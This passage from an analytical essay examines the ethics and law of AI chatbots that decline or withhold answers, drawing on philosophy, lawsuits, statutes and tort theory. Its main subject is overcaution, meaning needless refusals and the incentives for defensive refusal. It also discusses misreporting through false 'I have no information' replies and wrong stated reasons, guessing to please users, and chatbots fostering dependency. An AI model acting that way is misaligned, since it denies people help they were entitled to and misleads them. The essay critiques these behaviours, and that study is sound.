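Developers can also foresee more consequences as evidence accumulates. Before studies like that of Marcoccia and colleagues, it was easier for a company to assume that users would discount a doubtful answer.

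### Whether withholding is only an omission

Many people think that harming somebody is worse than failing to help them. Misdirecting a lost traveller, for example, wrongs them in a way that walking past does not. On this view, a developer is responsible when its model makes false statements, but not when it declines to answer.

Training a model to refuse is an act, but that proves little about what developers owe the people it refuses. A shopkeeper acts when locking the door at night, and customers who arrive late have no complaint. A better test is whether the person ends up worse off than if the assistant had never existed. A customer who is told "I can't help with that, but our pharmacist can" loses a few seconds. If the pharmacy closed its telephone line when it launched the assistant, the same customer has lost a way of getting help. And if the assistant falsely replies that it has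 no information, it misleads the customer as well as withholding an answer.

Whether a person can ask elsewhere matters for the same reason. The alprazolam patient had already tried two obvious sources before asking a chatbot, although they could still have gone to urgent care. Some people ask a chatbot because they don't want to ask anyone else. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* (2026) notes that harm reduction organisations, which try to make drug use less dangerous, see users turning to AI for information they feel too stigmatised to seek from clinicians, and argues that a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions drives these people to less reliable sources.

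People also won't look for a source they don't know they need. A customer who concludes that nobody knows whether two ibuprofen tablets are equivalent won't look any further. "You can ask elsewhere" is therefore a fair defence only if the reply makes clear that an answer may exist elsewhere and if the user can realistically get it.

Within these limits, developers are responsible for the patterns of declining and guessing that they could have measured, and deployers are responsible for the rules they add. Both need a stronger justification when the user is misled or cannot get help elsewhere.

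### Whether a non-answer commits anyone to anything

A friend who tells you that the bank is open on Sunday makes a commitment to you that this is true, so you in particular may complain if it is shut. Löhr argues that chatbots create a new kind of responsibility gap. We can make sense of their statements and promises only as personal commitments of this kind, but a chatbot seems unable to hold a commitment, and nobody else has made one.

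Most philosophers who have discussed the problem treat a chatbot as a proxy through which the company speaks. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. A person who orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa has a contract with Amazon. But Löhr thinks the proxy account fails for a system that keeps learning in its owner's home. Suppose a future Alexa agrees to turn the oven on at six and doesn't. Amazon can reply that the device isn't defective and needs time to learn, which leaves nobody responsible for the broken promise. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and prefers the first option.

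The example depends on the system learning after it is sold. The pharmacy's assistant doesn't adapt to each customer, so its developer can test the version that customers will use. The proxy account works well for a sentence the pharmacy dictated, such as "I have no information about that product".

A non-answer can still create commitments. "I don't know" and "nobody knows" are both claims, and either can be false. A question is also a kind of request, and Löhr observes that a request normally commits the hearer either to grant it or to justify rejecting it. If that is right, a user who is told only "I can't answer that" is still owed a reason. A user who gets an error message from a filter can fairly complain about the missing reason too, even though the message makes no claim that could be false.

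Some philosophers deny that chatbots can make commitments. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that only something others can sanction can make assertions. According to Jürgen Habermas, a speaker implicitly claims that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere. Monti (2026) draws on this view in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* to argue that a language model has no relation to the world, to other people or to an inner life that could back such claims. For similar reasons, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology. If so, the "I'm sorry" at the start of many refusals is a formality.

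The argument that developers are responsible doesn't depend on whether a chatbot can itself owe anyone an explanation. A medicine leaflet can't make claims of its own or be sorry, but if it omits a warning, people know whom to ask about it. If a chatbot can't owe the customer an explanation, there is more reason to expect one from the company.

### The right to receive information

The philosopher Étienne Brown argues in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that freedom of expression protects people who want to listen as well as those who speak, so a rule about what chatbots may say can restrict their users' freedom. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights includes the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority". American courts recognise something similar. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* cites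 a Supreme Court case about Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices, in which the Court held that the public had an interest in accurate prices.

The right as Article 10 states it does not entitle the customer in case C to hear about the cheaper ibuprofen from the pharmacy. In the Virginia case the state was stopping pharmacists from speaking, whereas in case C no public authority interferes and the pharmacy itself prefers to stay silent.

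Brown distinguishes two readings of the right. On the first, governments respect it by not interfering with the flow of information, so a law that forbids chatbots to answer certain questions would violate it. On the second, the right can require governments to act, for example by making private media present different views fairly. A government that took the second reading could require chatbots to tell users when they are withholding an answer because of a policy. In the United States, developers might object that such a law interferes with their speech, since the Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation rules as expressive choices in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Brown is not sure that this reasoning applies here, because users may not see a company's moderation rule as a message.

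The right to receive information has more force when the government runs the chatbot, as with America.gov. The defense that a private speaker is free to keep quiet is weaker there, because a public authority is withholding its own information. But a right to receive what others are willing to say doesn't automatically include a right to make the government speak.

### Suits that say a chatbot should have stopped

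In the best-known lawsuits over chatbots, the plaintiffs complain of too much conversation rather than too little. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let product liability claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

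In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Among other things, they asked the court to require ChatGPT to refuse questions about suicide methods and end such conversations automatically. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes similar allegations that ChatGPT-4o encouraged psychological dependency while its safeguards failed to escalate signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

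LawAI considers a related duty from the Californian case *Tarasoff*, which requires therapists to protect people whom a patient threatens. If courts extended this duty to AI companies, a company might have to act on a user's messages to protect someone at risk. The duty wouldn't require the chatbot to answer the user's question.

### Statutes on referrals and professional advice

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run "companion" chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. Injured users can sue. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to making a bad non-answer unlawful. A companion chatbot that replied only "I can't discuss that" to such a user could put its operator in breach because it gave no referral, but the company would still be free to decline the rest of the conversation.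 The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service, such as the pharmacy's.

Other laws encourage developers to have their systems decline more often. California's AB 489 bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000. The purpose is clear, since an unlicensed person can't offer therapy either. But a company that is unsure what counts as therapy can avoid a fine by having its chatbot decline anything close to it, and the Illinois law has no penalty for declining too much.

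### Whether withholding can be a legal wrong

American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so a company that never answered health questions would face little legal risk. Gringras (2026), in *Defensive AI*, argues that answering some of them increases that risk. Under a well-established principle of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, someone who volunteers to help and does it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increases the risk of harm or the person being helped relied on the help.

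In a 1935 New York case, *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.*, a woman fell ill in a department store and staff moved her to its infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had no duty to treat her, but by taking her out of sight it had cut her off from people who might have called an ambulance. Gringras compares this with a chatbot that tells a user with headaches, weight loss and failing peripheral vision that screens often cause eye strain. These symptoms can indicate a pituitary tumour, and the chatbot's answer removes the worry that would have sent the user to a doctor.

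The comparison is persuasive when an AI system falsely reassures a user, but it doesn't extend to cases where the system openly refuses to answer. By Gringras's reasoning, a user who gets no answer stays worried and still has a reason to see a doctor. A company that took the theory seriously could protect itself by declining all health questions, which is the opposite of what Gringras wants.

Gringras also argues that withholding is a design defect. A claimant alleging a design defect usually has to show that a safer design was possible. By this argument, the developer already has one, because the same model tells doctors more. The argument relies on *IatroBench*, but the revised version of that study weakens it. The independent judge found almost no difference between Opus's replies to patients and to doctors. It found a large difference for Llama 4, but that model also did badly with doctors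 in the main scoring, so it is a poor example of a safer design already in use.

English law is no clearer. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) explains that claimants have to find a developer, operator or deployer to sue, because an AI system isn't a legal person. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) summarises a legal statement on AI liability, which suggests that the maker of a program for reading medical scans may owe a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. On that reasoning, a patient has a stronger claim if the program misses a tumour without warning than if it declines to read the scan, because the radiologist can see that a declined scan still needs reading. It is also unclear whether a service like ChatGPT Health is a "product". Under the old rule,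 software had to come on a disk or similar object to count as one, but Outer Temple Chambers regards that rule as increasingly out of date.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, when a defect causes death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning, and whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A symptom checker that left out an emergency warning could therefore be defective. The rule would be much harder to apply to an open refusal by a general assistant. The customer who overpaid for ibuprofen has no claim, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial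 losses.

None of these rules makes it a wrong in itself to withhold an answer needlessly. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, no court had yet said, as of April 2026, what a reasonable AI system would do. Giving a false reason for not answering is riskier. If the pharmacy's assistant falsely claims to have no information about a rival's tablets and the customer buys the expensive ones, consumer laws against misleading sales practices might apply, regardless of the rules on AI.

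Companies therefore risk more by giving a harmful answer than by refusing needlessly. Gringras compares this with defensive medicine. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93% said they practised it, for example by ordering tests mainly to avoid being sued. An AI company can be defensive more easily than a doctor, because it loses almost nothing by refusing.

### What developers should do, and what it would cost

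**Developers owe people the true reason.** If a request normally calls for an answer or a justification, a system that declines should say whether it lacks the information, has classed the answer as dangerous or is following a company's rule. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that users will appreciate this if it doesn't happen too often. The main difficulty is engineering, because a model's explanation for declining can be wrong. Developers would need to record whether a filter, an instruction or the model itself stopped the answer, and test whether the stated reason matches that record.

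**Developers should point people to a source they can use.** *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) takes several principles from clinical guidance for conversations about suicide, including naming a specific source of help and asking what stops the person from using it. They also suit the alprazolam patient, who had already explained why the standard advice wouldn't work. Someone has to keep the contact details correct for every country the service reaches. Referrals can also become a way of getting rid of people. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) observes that a patient who keeps being sent elsewhere may feel rejected.

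When a question has both an innocent and a dangerous reading, asking one clarifying question before refusing may be enough to help the innocent user. The extra exchange takes time, which matters in an emergency, and dishonest users will give the innocent explanation. Clarifying questions therefore suit cases where a wrong guess about the user does limited harm, such as the question about getting tired after a drink, but not requests for weapons.

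Deployers should publish a list of the topics that are off limits for their systems. This causes them little trouble beyond some embarrassment and the work of keeping the list current. The duty is strongest for public bodies and for services that people can't easily replace.

**Developers should measure over-abstention as well as harmful answers**, because they can't justify a rate of needless refusals they have never measured. The figures should cover different languages and kinds of user, since an average can hide a high refusal rate for one group. This is the most expensive of the duties because experts have to write realistic questions and list what a good reply must contain. The work needs experts because an automated judge with lenient instructions may miss what a reply leaves out. In *IatroBench*, the independent judge found no harm in 87% of the replies that the more detailed scoring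 had marked as harmful by omission.

**AI systems shouldn't guess to please users.** A company that replaces guesses with honest non-answers should expect lower ratings. Nahar and colleagues give a rough idea of how much lower. Average satisfaction was 3.38 out of 5 with a system that answered every question, half of them falsely, and 3.21 with one that declined 2 questions in 18 and explained why.
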